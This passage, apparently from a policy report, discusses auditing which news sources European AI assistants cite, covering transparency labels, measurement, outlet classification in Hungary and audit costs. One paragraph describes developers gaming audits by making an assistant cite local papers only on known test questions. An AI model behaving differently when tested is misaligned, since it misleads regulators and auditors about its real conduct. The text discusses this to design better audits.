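The existing rule closest to IPPR's label is Article 50(4) of the AI Act. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that it has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI-generated text published to inform the public. The rule concerns whether AI produced a text, whereas IPPR's label would show where the information came from. A private answer to one user also may not count as published text.

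A label for the answer about rents might read "three news reports, one government page, no academic studies". Users would see it without clicking, which is an advantage over links. But the rules would have to define which sources count as used. ChatGPT retrieves many more pages than it cites and opens very few of them, so the same answer could have three different labels, depending on whether the rules count pages retrieved, opened or cited. Information from the model's training would have no identifiable source, and should be marked that way on the label rather than left blank. The label would also reveal little about viewpoint.

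Labels might be more useful to regulators than to readers. If every answer carried a machine-readable label, an auditor could easily count source types and check a sample against the operator's logs. IPPR's proposal does not show whether labels would change what readers believe.

### Whether to measure before intervening

Measurement lets a regulator act without deciding what an assistant should say about a topic such as rents. For example, the regulator can report that local newspapers disappeared from an assistant's answers in March, and the company can explain whether it changed its search provider, lost a licence or ran into new crawler blocks, each of which would call for a different remedy. Dragomir writes that many publishers recognised their dependence on social media and search only after it had become hard to escape, and warns that regulators who wait for perfect laws will again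 act too late.

Measurement still involves political judgements, particularly about which outlets count as independent. Hungary's election in April 2026 ended 16 years of Fidesz government, and changes at the public broadcaster and pro-Orbán outlets followed. Many of the assistants' warnings about Hungarian outlets described the earlier period. A regulator classifying those outlets would have had to decide when the old labels stopped applying, and a new government might have wanted to influence that decision. Dragomir therefore calls for an independent body, a public method, appeals against decisions that affect an outlet's visibility, and no state list of approved media.

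Companies could also game the tests. A developer that knew the 90 Dutch questions could make its assistant cite local newspapers only when answering those. Keeping the questions secret and testing from accounts that look like ordinary users' would make this harder, and comparing test results with totals from real use would help expose it. MJRC promises to publish its prompts and coding rules so that others can check and repeat its work. Its Hungarian page shows only examples of the thousands of prompts it used, which is a reasonable compromise between openness and secrecy.

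Quarterly audits would miss short episodes, such as Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. Asking six assistants the same 20 questions every week, five times each, would add 31,200 answers a year and cost about €1,560, excluding any human checking. This would catch a large shift in sources or tone, but not a subtle one. A duty to report major changes to models, system prompts and search providers would help auditors decide when to run a full test.

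The most serious objection is that publishing the results may change nothing. CMPF has run the Monitor for more than a decade, and market concentration is still the highest risk it finds. The risk might have been greater without the Monitor, though, and CMPF credits its research with helping to shape the debate on the European Media Freedom Act. Even if it did, that influence took years and came through legislation rather than by embarrassing companies. Dragomir expects AI companies to behave differently once they know that regulators are watching their sources, but does not test this. The study's timetable wisely does not depend on such a change. The first year would establish a baseline, the second identify trends, and the third connect the findings to enforcement, funding and policy.
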